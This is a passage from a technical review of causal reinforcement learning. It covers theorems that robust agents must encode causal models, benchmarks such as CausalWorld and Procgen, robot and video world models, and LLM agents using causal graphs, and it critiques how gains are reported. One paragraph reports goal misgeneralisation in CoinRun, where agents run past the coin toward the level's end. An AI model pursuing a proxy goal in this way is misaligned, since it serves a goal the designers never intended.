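1. Prevent the rain. The agent chooses smooth wheels.
2. Find an intervention that makes the other action best, such as preventing the rain and wetting the rail by hand.
3. Mix the two, using the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. Tell the agent q, but not which intervention happened.
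4. Vary q and record where the agent changes wheels.

The rail is dry with probability 0.8q, so smooth wheels are best when 0.8q is above 1/2, or q above 0.625. The experimenter sees the switch at 0.625 and calculates 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. Without rain, the rail must therefore be dry with probability 0.8 and wet with probability 0.2. (The informal outline of the proof gives the direction of the switch the wrong way round, but the full proof has it right.)

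The experimenter then repeats the procedure with forced rain, this time drying the rail by hand in the second intervention. The agent switches wheels at 0.556, which gives a probability of 0.9 that the rail is wet. Without rain the probability was 0.2, so rain affects the rail. If the experimenter leaves the rain alone, the agent switches at 0.847, which means that the rail is wet 41% of the time. The chance of rain is then (0.41 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2) = 0.3. The agent's choice of wheels thus reveals how often it rains, although rain affects the utility only through the rail. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the direct causes of the utility to their causes.

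An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69 in the test without rain. The experimenter's estimate of the probability of a wet rail would then lie between 0.11 and 0.27. With forced rain, the estimate would be at least 0.82, so the experimenter could still detect the arrow from rain to the rail, but could miss a much weaker effect because of the error.

Richens and Everitt turned this procedure into a causal discovery algorithm and tested it on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden binary variables and a binary decision. The algorithm found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing, even when the agent's regret could be as large as 30% of the pre-shift difference in expected utility between the two decisions.

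In this experiment, a program made the agents' decisions instead of a trained network. It computed the best decision and chose at random between the two whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. The experiment therefore shows that the reconstruction tolerates mistakes, but not that training produces agents to which the theorem applies.

### How demanding the assumptions are

The set of shifts covers every variable in the environment, and the agent must do well under every mixture of shifts. With fewer shifts, an agent can be perfectly robust while knowing much less. Suppose only the frequency of rain changes, and the agent always knows the new frequency. It should fit rough wheels whenever the chance of rain is above 3/7. That threshold is the same whether rain raises the probability of a wet rail from 0.2 to 0.9 or from 0.35 to 0.7. An agent that knows only the threshold has no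 regret under any of these shifts, and its policy shows that rain makes the rail wetter but not by how much. Richens and Everitt likewise expect that robustness to fewer shifts requires only part of the causal model.

The agent also knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption strengthens their result. Adapting to a known shift is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so any knowledge required for the easier task is also required for the harder one.

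But it makes their robust agent quite different from one that relies only on invariant relations. In the earlier example of the reversed velocity sensor, predicting from the push alone gave an error of 1. An agent that has the causal model and knows about the reversal can change the sign of the reading and reduce the error to 1/2. The theorem therefore does not support discarding effects of the target, since an agent needs to know about them to minimise its error after each shift.

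The conclusion that an agent must already hold a causal model applies only to zero-shot adaptation, the case Richens and Everitt emphasise. An agent that forgets everything and learns from scratch by trial and error in each shifted environment could also end up with a low-regret policy in every one. These policies together would determine a causal model, but the agent would not have had that model before the shifts.

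The most restrictive assumption for RL is that the agent's decision affects the utility only directly, not by changing other variables that affect it. Choosing wheels does not change the weather or the rail. Pushing a cart changes its position, which determines the reward, so the theorem does not cover this task or most other control tasks. Treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision, with the return as its utility, does not solve the problem. The theorem assumes the utility function is known, and a function that gives the return of every policy would already contain the law of motion.

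Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this assumption, because it mainly simplifies the proofs. The title of a later paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, indicates that it extends the result in this way.

### Goals that take many steps

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study sequential tasks in which the goal varies instead of the environment. The agent observes the full state, receives a goal and acts until it succeeds or fails. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

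The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. Under these assumptions, the policy determines each transition probability P(s′ | s, a), written P below, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

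For P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045. If the failure rate δ rises to 0.9, the bound rises to 0.13, but increasing the goal depth n to 901 brings it back to 0.045. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it achieves very long goals at a fixed fraction of the best possible rate. However, the agent may know almost nothing about how often a rare event occurs. For P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself.

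The proof again uses a switch between two choices. Suppose that a certain push brings the cart to the mark with probability 0.7. The goal is to make ten such attempts, returning to the start each time, and the agent must commit at the outset to either at most r successes or more than r. The best choice is "more than r" up to r = 6 and "at most r" from r = 7. From this switch alone, an observer can infer that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts narrow the range.

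Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent that is optimal for single-step goals places no useful limits on the transition probabilities. To reach the mark on the next step, the agent needs to know only which push is most likely to succeed, and this can be the same push for very different probabilities.

Model recovery was tested in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Because the agents failed completely at some goals, the theorem's bound did not apply to them. Good average performance was still enough to recover the model in this small environment. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's average regret stayed within 0.04.

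### Why transition probabilities are less than a causal graph

A table of transition probabilities predicts the next state as a whole, but it may not show which part of that state caused which. Suppose each push turns on a warning light and a brake together half the time, and neither the rest of the time. The light may trigger the brake, or the brake may trigger the light, but the transition probabilities are the same in both cases. An agent that knows them can plan for any goal as long as nobody interferes.

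Removing the bulb from a brake light disables the brake if the light triggers the brake, but not if the brake triggers the light. An agent needs to know the causal direction to adapt to this shift. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

The difference disappears under CDL's assumptions because the transition probabilities are then enough to determine the causal graph. The most important assumption is that every cause comes one step before its effect, but cameras and other sensors often record both in the same step. Someone also has to divide the state into variables first.

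### Weaker assumptions and what they cost

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) criticises both theorems for assuming deterministic policies and a limit on the agent's worst-case regret. Many RL algorithms use stochastic policies, and no realistic agent does well at every goal. Nayebi's version allows stochastic policies and limits only the average regret over a set of test goals like the one with ten pushes.

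The conclusion is also weaker. With an average regret of 0.05, Nayebi's bound on the average error in the transition probabilities is about 0.24 for n = 100 attempts and 0.085 for n = 10,000, ignoring a term that shrinks as 1/n. The bound never falls below 0.05, however many attempts the goals involve, whereas in the 2025 theorem longer goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

Nayebi also proves that even exact transition probabilities do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions. Suppose a push to the left and a push to the right each succeed half the time. They might always succeed or fail together, or exactly one might succeed on each occasion. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but the answer to "would the other push have worked?" differs. Answering it requires an SCM that specifies how the same noise affects both actions.

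If the agent cannot see the full state, its behaviour may not even determine the transition probabilities, because different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Nayebi proves that an agent with low regret must still distinguish in memory between histories that lead to clearly different predictions, if the test goals depend on the difference. For example, the cart agent that may be watching from either side of the rail has to remember the result of its trial push.

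*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem in a similar way. It also shows that the agent need not be competent at every combination of sub-goals, because competence at goals that combine only two alternatives is enough.

### Prerequisite, by-product and built-in prior

All these theorems are about the information a policy contains. The probability 0.2 can be inferred from a table that lists the best wheels for every value of q, even though the number appears nowhere in the table. In the same sense, a policy can encode a causal model even if the agent has no graph inside it and doesn't use one to plan. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model or knows it in any deeper sense.

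A causal model can be a prerequisite for robustness, a by-product of training for it, or a prior that the designer builds in. The 2024 theorem supports the claim that it is a prerequisite if robustness means low regret under the whole class of shifts. It does not show that an agent needs a full causal model to cope with new wall colours or a slightly rougher rail.

Whether training produces a causal model is a separate question. Richens and Everitt argue that agents trained to earn reward in many environments have an incentive to learn one, since they cannot generalise fully without it. This could help explain how large agents with no causal prior manage new tasks. As an early sign, they cite a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It had learnt an internal representation of the board, and when researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions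 changed accordingly.

But an incentive to learn a causal model does not guarantee that an agent can learn one. If the training data are compatible with two causal graphs that call for different actions after a shift, no learning method can guarantee low regret under both without further assumptions. In Richens and Everitt's example, as with the storks and births, a learner that has features and labels from only one environment generally cannot tell whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features. Unlabelled features from shifted environments can help, because changing the labels alters the features only if the labels cause them. Robust agents therefore face the same shortage of varied data as methods that search for a graph explicitly.

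The theorems do not directly support building a causal graph into an agent by hand. A robust agent must in some sense have learned a causal model, but this does not show that building one in is the best way to make an agent robust. Richens and colleagues say that their result motivates explicitly model-based agents, because an agent cannot avoid learning a model. The result does remove one argument for model-free training, which is that it spares the agent from having to learn a model. But if a model-free agent learns the model anyway, the case for an explicit one has to rest on other advantages, such as needing less data or being easier to inspect.

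Inspection may also be possible without an explicit model, since both proofs include a way to extract one from a capable agent. Richens and colleagues suggest using the extracted model to check an agent's plans for safety. But the 2025 method uses about n goals for each combination of state, action and next state, so the number of goals grows quickly with the number of states. With 20 states, five actions and n = 50, it already uses 100,000 goals, and a camera image has far more than 20 possible states.

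Bareinboim and colleagues propose that an agent should maintain an explicit causal model, such as a causal graph. They call causal knowledge indispensable for the tasks they study, which include learning from confounded records. Richens and Everitt note that earlier theory of this kind usually expresses all of an agent's assumptions as causal ones. Neural networks also rely on many other inductive biases, so using this theory to prove that every robust agent needs causal knowledge would be circular.

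An explicit causal model does make some kinds of planning straightforward, provided the model is right. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent has a causal model and treats each shift as an intervention on it. If the agent does not know which shift has occurred, it keeps a joint belief about the current state and the shift, which it updates as it acts. The best achievable value is still a piecewise linear and convex function of this belief, as in ordinary POMDPs, so existing planning methods still apply.

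*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) directly compares built-in causal graphs with graphs that agents based on large language models learn for themselves. Some agents receive the true causal structure, some recover it by intervening and recording the responses, and others use only observed sequences or no world model. The study does not assume that agents given the true structure will do best.

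## Comparisons with methods that make no causal assumptions

The usual ways to prepare an agent for new environments without a causal model are to train it in more environments, randomise the simulator, alter the training images, or start from a large pretrained network. A causal method is worth its extra assumptions only if it beats these alternatives, and few experiments test whether it does. No benchmark seems to have scores for all the main causal methods and the main alternatives.

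### What the benchmarks change

| Benchmark | What differs in the test | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Procgen | Whole levels, generated from a new seed | Pixels |
| CoinRun with the coin moved | The position of the coin | Pixels |
| DeepMind Control Suite with distractions | Backgrounds, colours or camera | Pixels |
| CausalWorld | Any physical property, colour or goal the researcher selects | Pixels, or positions and velocities |

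In Procgen, one random seed determines a level's layout, enemies and background together, so researchers can't tell from a low score on new levels which change caused it. Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues (2020) introduced CausalWorld, a benchmark that lets researchers change one variable at a time. They point out that CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, has no such control.

The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated robot tasks, including Cheetah Run. Altered versions put random colours or videos behind the robot, or move the camera, but keep the same physics and reward. For observation shifts like these, data augmentation is the natural alternative to a causal method. It alters the training images, for example by recolouring them, and trains the agent to act as it would have on the originals.

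In the two training rooms, randomly recolouring the wall would break the link between paint and friction, so the agent could no longer use the colour to guess how the cart will roll. The designer still needs some causal knowledge to choose alterations that leave the best action unchanged. Flipping the picture left to right, unlike recolouring the wall, reverses the direction of the best push. Augmentation also cannot prepare an agent for a sanded rail, because no alteration of the old pictures shows how a cart rolls on a rougher surface.

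In their background test on Cheetah Run, Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with methods that didn't use data augmentation, so the test doesn't show whether recolouring the two training backgrounds would have worked as well.

In CoinRun, the coin normally lies at the far end of the level, so the training levels don't separate reward for reaching the coin from reward for reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then tested them with the coin elsewhere. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal.

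Training on more levels of the same kind cannot rule out that the agent has learned to run to the end instead of fetching the coin, because both earn the same reward in all of them. Invariant causal prediction (ICP) cannot separate the two explanations either. The simplest remedy is to move the coin in some of the training levels. If the coin is moved in 2% of 10,000 levels, an agent that always runs to the end can miss up to 200 rewards. A designer who knows that only the coin matters could instead build this into a causal prior, but the same knowledge is enough to decide which levels to add.

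### Randomisation in CausalWorld

CausalWorld simulates TriFinger, a three-fingered robot. The robot has to move blocks into a goal shape, and its score is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill. Researchers can set gravity, friction, colours, and the mass, size and position of each block. Every variable has a range A, meant for training, and a separate range B, meant for testing. For example, floor friction is 0.3 to 0.6 in range A and 0.6 to 0.8 in range B.

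The agent receives either six camera images or a list of numbers, such as the positions of its joints and the blocks. With the list, it doesn't have to discover the main variables, but it still cannot observe the physical parameters that the researcher randomises.

Ahmed and colleagues trained agents with PPO, SAC and TD3, three standard algorithms that make no causal assumptions. They trained 180 agents in total, using each algorithm on four tasks with three training schedules and five random seeds. In the first schedule, the environment never changed. In the second, the goal had a new position and orientation in every episode, and in the third, all variables were randomised at once within range A.

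Agents trained with random goals did well on other goals from range A, whereas those trained on a fixed goal did not. But agents trained with everything randomised rarely learnt anything useful, even after 100 million steps. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that these agents may have needed more training, or that no single policy works for all parameter values when the agent cannot observe them. The second problem resembles that of the cart that has to use the same push on smooth and rough rails. An agent with memory, or one that estimates change factors as AdaRL does, might avoid it, but the experiment did not include one. No algorithm learnt to stack two blocks under any of the schedules.

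In these first results on the CausalWorld benchmark, domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings during training, helped when it varied the goal but failed when it varied everything. The benchmark's name refers to its adjustable variables, and the results do not show whether causal methods do better on it.

He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, did test a causal method there. Their method, CausalCF, adds a learnt vector to the observations of a SAC agent:

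1. A trained agent acts for 30 steps, and a network observes what happens.
2. The researchers change the goal and show the network the new starting point.
3. The network learns to predict the next states in the changed environment. Its last hidden layer provides the vector, which the researchers call a causal representation.
4. A SAC agent learns the task with this vector attached to every observation.
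5. After 1.5 million steps, the method updates the vector every 500,000 steps, using the current agent.

He and colleagues compared CausalCF with plain SAC, SAC trained on random goals, and a version of CausalCF that never updates the vector. They trained each agent to push a block, then ran it on the benchmark's twelve tests, five of which use range B. CausalCF did at least as well as the others in ten tests. They also reused its vector to train a new agent to pick up blocks. In eight of the twelve tests, that agent did at least as well as one without the vector.

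The vector seems unlikely to give the agent any information about what has changed. The description of the method implies that the vector stays constant between updates, so it is the same for a light block and a heavy one. A neural network could learn the effect of a constant input through its own bias terms, so any benefit must come from easier training rather than from information about the new environment. He and colleagues also don't report the number of random seeds for these comparisons, and all the competing methods are versions of SAC.

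There is little other evidence from CausalWorld. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) names two methods tested on it for transfer or zero-shot generalisation. *Exploring CausalWorld* (2024) is, by its own account, the first study to use it with transfer and training schedules as a main aim.

### Robot policies under visual shifts

The most direct evidence on large pretrained models comes from robot policies. *CSWAM* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds on FastWAM, a policy that learns to predict both future video and the robot's actions. In use, FastWAM takes only the current images as input and outputs only actions. CSWAM adds features of recent frames from V-JEPA 2.1, a video network trained to predict hidden parts of a clip. The "causal" in CSWAM's name again refers only to the order of the frames, and the method has no causal graph and no test for invariance.

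Liu and colleagues trained both policies on 2,500 demonstrations of 50 two-armed tasks in clean simulated scenes, then tested them in both clean and randomised scenes. Some versions had also learnt from 5,000 hours of other robot data.

| Policy | Other robot data | Success in clean scenes | Success in randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | No | 63.7% | 1.8% |
| FastWAM | Yes | 76.7% | 10.2% |
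| CSWAM | No | 78.5% | 9.4% |
| CSWAM | Yes | 84.5% | 45.2% |

Used alone, the robot data and the video features each raised success in randomised scenes by about 8 points. Together they raised it by 43 points. The training data still mattered more than either. When the training set also included 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes, CSWAM succeeded in 94.3% of randomised scenes. Part of this gain must come from having eleven times as many demonstrations, but success in clean scenes rose by only 10 points, to 94.7%, so most of the gain probably came from the demonstrations' variety.

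Randomisation worked much better here than in CausalWorld. One likely reason is that a new background doesn't change the right movement, whereas a heavier block or a slippery floor may.

Liu and colleagues also tested the two policies on real robots that sorted toys and folded towels. They changed the surroundings, then also the lighting and tabletop, and finally the objects and containers. FastWAM succeeded in 33 of 120 trials (27.5%) and CSWAM in 84 of 120 (70.0%). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance in the individual trials. It shows that a policy can become considerably more robust to new appearances without explicit causal assumptions, though a 30% failure rate is still high for a household robot.

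Published field deployments of causal RL methods are hard to find. The eleven environments that da Costa Cunha and colleagues built are all simulations, including those modelled on medical dosing, pricing and advertising. AC-State learnt from a real robot arm in a laboratory, and Saengkyongam and colleagues used real patient records, but neither method was deployed in that work. Companies may have used such methods without publishing the results, so the lack of published deployments is weak evidence about whether they would work.

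### Familiar parts in new combinations

A causal method should have its clearest advantage when an agent meets familiar states and actions in new combinations. Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested world models without causal graphs on this problem in *AnyGoal*. In one of their tasks, Push-T, an expert pushes a block to a target, so it nearly always moves towards the block. A model trained on recordings of the expert is then used to plan in Avoid-T, where the agent has to avoid the block. The physics is the same, and each position and movement is familiar by itself.

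A world model can fail this test because it has learnt the expert's behaviour instead of the physics. Suppose a dot at position x moves by the chosen action a, so x′ = x + a, and the expert always moves it one step towards zero. The rule "x′ is one step closer to zero" fits recordings of the expert perfectly without using the action. If an agent at x = 3 considers the action +1, the true next position is 4, but the rule predicts 2.

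Nam and colleagues looked for this fault by changing the action in each model's input and measuring how much the prediction changed. The predictions changed less in regions where the expert nearly always took the same action. This is what we would expect from models that have learnt the expert's habits, though a small change does not by itself make a prediction wrong.

The benchmark has eight variants of four tasks. Nam and colleagues tested five world models that work from images and three that receive the true state of the environment, using three random seeds. The models given the true state could still plan well when the agent only had to move through free space. Giving them the right variables was not enough in variants that required contact with objects, where planning became worse and prediction errors often grew by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

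The models that worked from images also had trouble in free space. In a task where an agent moves between two rooms, they predicted the new routes more accurately than the old ones but planned worse. The learnt features may distort the differences between positions that a planner relies on. Average prediction error can therefore be a poor guide to whether a world model is useful for control.

Nam and colleagues argue that sparse mechanisms could help. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a room with a block to its left or right, and the expert always moves towards the block. A dense model also uses the block's position to predict the agent's next position, and its training data contain no moves away from the block. But if the model uses only the agent's present position and the action, its training data cover moves in both directions from the middle, so its inputs are familiar. Their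 formal result assumes that the model has learnt the right mechanism and that the relevant inputs stay within the range covered in training.

This is the argument behind CDL, but it no longer applies at contact, when the sparse model also needs the block's position. Nam and colleagues did not test a model with a causal graph, so their results show a weakness in current world models but do not show that causal models overcome it.

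### Changing one thing in a video

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What-If World*, tested whether video generators respond correctly to a single physical change. Each test starts from a real image of traffic or a robot arm and has two prompts that differ in one detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard. Neither prompt describes the outcome. The generator produces a video for each prompt, and another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, assesses whether the videos differ in the way physics predicts. Cai and colleagues checked these assessments against human ratings.

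The benchmark contains 319 such pairs and changes six kinds of variable: friction, material, obstacles, and the position, force and timing of an action. None of the nine generators scored above 52% on the paired measure, and the four open-source ones scored around 28%. Most scored much higher when the judge scored each video separately. A generator can produce two convincing videos of a braking car and still fail the paired measure because the videos are nearly the same.

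The models scored 40.4% on changes in force but only 14.2% on changes in surface friction. Cai and colleagues think the models do better when the consequence of a change is easy to see. A planner that used such a generator to compare actions on dry and icy roads could easily choose the wrong action.

The prompts are text, so some failures may come from misinterpreting the instruction rather than from modelling the physics badly. The benchmark also tests video generators, not the agents that might use them. A policy can do well without an accurate video model, as FastWAM does in familiar scenes after it stops generating video.

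### Agents based on language models

The language-model agents in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* use several modules, which are tools or services. For example, a shop's agent may use one module for payments and another for deliveries. The agent needs to know how a change in one module will affect the others.

The study's first theorem concerns a world model that learns from recorded actions when a hidden cause affects both the actions and their consequences. When an agent sets the action itself, the model's mean squared error is at least

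the average of (true mean outcome of the intervention − model's prediction)².

The study calls this the interventional risk gap. In the earlier log of 1,000 decisions, the mean reward after action 1 was 0.9, but taking action 1 in every case would give a mean of 0.5. A model that predicts 0.9 has an extra squared error of (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.16, no matter how many decisions it learns from. The error can also carry over to a second module. If that module doubles the value it receives from the first, the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.8 and the extra squared error from 0.16 to 0.64.

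The proposed method, Causal Compose, records which actions in one module precede changes in another. It keeps an arrow between two modules if at least one of N trials shows the expected response. If an agent performs the relevant action in a share q of trials and detects the response with probability r, the chance of missing a true arrow is at most e^(−Nqr). With q = 0.5, r = 0.2 and 50 trials, this bound is about 0.7%.

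The guarantee covers missing arrows but not false ones. If two unrelated modules change together by coincidence in 1% of trials, the chance of at least one such match in 50 trials is 39%, and one match is enough for the formal rule to keep a false arrow. The method also checks whether the direction and delay of the response are consistent, which should remove some of these errors, but the theorem doesn't quantify this.

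The synthetic test results match the theory's predictions. When hidden confounding rose from none to its highest level, the squared error of a model trained on observed sequences rose from 0.043 to 16.3, while the error of a model with the true causal structure stayed at 0.040. The causal model's advantage shrank by about half when the observed action gave more information about the hidden cause.

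The main agent tests used ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

| World model | ALFWorld | τ-bench, shop | τ-bench, airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 38.1% | 18.2% |
| Observed sequences | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Statistical correlations | 35.1% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| True causal structure supplied | 42.5% | 52.4% | 23.8% |
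| Causal Compose | 49.6% | 54.9% | 39.1% |

The study mainly compares Causal Compose with the model of observed sequences, which it beats by 12 percentage points on ALFWorld. But that model did worse than having no world model, and Causal Compose's lead over having no world model is only 8 points. With ALFWorld's 134 tasks, if we treat the results as independent, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 6 points, so an 8-point lead could well be due to chance.

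On ALFWorld, an agent given the true causal structure solved only one more task than an agent with no world model. It also did worse than Causal Compose in all three columns, though Causal Compose could not have found a better graph than the true one. Causal Compose can also check whether an action's prerequisites are in place, ask the agent to revise the action, and compare the result with the prediction. These checks probably explain much of its advantage, and a designer could add many of them without learning a causal graph.

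The way the prompt presents the information also strongly affects success. On τ-bench, highlighting the current goal without changing the graphs raised success from 45% to 75% for agents with the true structure, and from 45% to 60% for agents that used discovered structure. If a comparison changes both the graph and the prompt, we therefore cannot tell how much the graph contributed.

APIBank, a test of software tool use, gives a more direct comparison of structures. Success was 3.6% with observed sequences, 4.6% with discovered causal structure and 5.7% with the true structure. This is the expected order, but all three agents failed nearly every task. The exact percentages would fit 7, 9 and 11 successes in 194 tasks, so each improvement may be only two tasks. On ScienceWorld, a text-based test of simple science experiments, the score rose from 14.8 with observed sequences to 17.7 with Causal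 Compose, and the agent made 42% fewer calls to the language model or its tools.

*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* warns that agent results without confidence intervals are diagnostic comparisons, not precise rankings. Its theorem also requires a hidden cause that influences the agent's recorded choices. The study creates one in its synthetic data but doesn't show that one exists in ALFWorld or τ-bench, and if none does, any gain on those benchmarks must have another source.

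### How to read the reported gains

The table lists tests of causal methods from several parts of the field, with CSWAM for comparison. Scores in different rows are not comparable.

| Study and method | What shifted | Who supplied the variables | Training environments | Main competitor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar and colleagues, IPO | Hinge friction, to 1.5 | Nobody; the policy used the full observation | 2 | Ordinary training, 78.2% | 81.0% |
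| Huang and colleagues, AdaRL | Gravity outside the training range | Simulator | 5 | PEARL, 435 | 508 |
| Ding and colleagues, RSC-SAC | Correlations between state variables, eight tasks | Simulator | 1 per task | Best on each task, 0.16–0.83 | 0.61–1.04 |
| Hwang and colleagues, FCDL | Position of a box with no current influence | Simulator | 1 | Dense network, 0.86 | 4.81 |
| Madapathi, AC-LSCM | Actions combined in pairs (excess violations, lower is better) | Designer | 1 | Best competitor, 0.28 | 0.18 |
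| He and colleagues, CausalCF | Blocks, goals, friction and other properties | Simulator, without the hidden physical parameters | 1, with random goals | SAC with random goals | At least as good as all competitors in 10 of 12 tests |
| da Costa Cunha and colleagues, CausalPPO | Inputs that revealed the best action became noise | Designer | 4 | PPO with all inputs, 15 | 500 |
| *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, Causal Compose | No specified shift; ALFWorld tasks | Researchers, by dividing the system into modules | Not applicable | No world model, 41.8% | 49.6% |
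| Liu and colleagues, CSWAM (no causal graph) | Surroundings, lighting and objects, real robots | Nobody | 1 set of demonstrations per task | FastWAM, 27.5% | 70.0% |

CausalPPO has the largest ratio in the table, but the shift in its test suited the method too well. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues added eight inputs to CartPole's usual four. The extra inputs indicated the best action during training but contained only noise during testing. Ordinary PPO learnt to use them, and its score fell from 416 to 15. CausalPPO could not learn to use them because the designer had withheld them.

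A fairer competitor would have used the same knowledge in another way, for example by replacing the eight inputs with noise in some training episodes. The main measure, the share of the generalisation gap that CausalPPO removed, also does not reflect any loss of performance in the training environments. With a heavier pole, CausalPPO's gap was close to zero, but it scored 346 in the training environments, while ordinary PPO scored 490.

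Some comparisons give the causal method information that its competitor lacks. In da Costa Cunha and colleagues' dosing, pricing and advertising tasks, the causal policy earned 65% more reward on average than the standard policy, but only the causal policy received a reading of the hidden cause. In four other tasks, where a hidden variable stayed fixed during each episode, their method used a recurrent network to infer that variable from earlier steps. It reached an average score of 98.7, against 74.7 for PPO without memory. PPO with memory could have used the same earlier steps, so without that comparison we cannot tell how much the causal part of the method added.

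Da Costa Cunha and colleagues trained an agent on clean images of a racing game and then let it adapt to heavy visual distractions. They report a 69% gain, but the percentage makes a weak result look strong. The score rose only from −43.0 to −13.1, in a game where a good driver scores around 900. The gain is also measured against the same agent before adaptation, not against another method. They list full fine-tuning as a competitor but give no score for it in the results table.

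Small numbers of runs add more uncertainty. CSR led Dreamer by 140 points in the Atari game Bank Heist, with five runs each, but the standard error of that difference is about 170, so the lead could easily disappear in a repeat. The choice of settings can also favour a method. For example, CDL's threshold came from a search that used the true causal graph.

Benchmarks can also understate the value of causal methods. If a test changes only the background, a designer can often imitate the change with augmentation, and a large pretrained network may already be insensitive to it. DomainBed and the tables of Nastl and Hardt also contain few shifts strong enough to make a spurious relation harmful. A more informative comparison would change friction, mass or the rules of contact, give all methods the same variables and equally varied training data, and include competitors with memory. CausalWorld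 makes much of this possible, but He and colleagues' comparison with versions of SAC falls well short of it.
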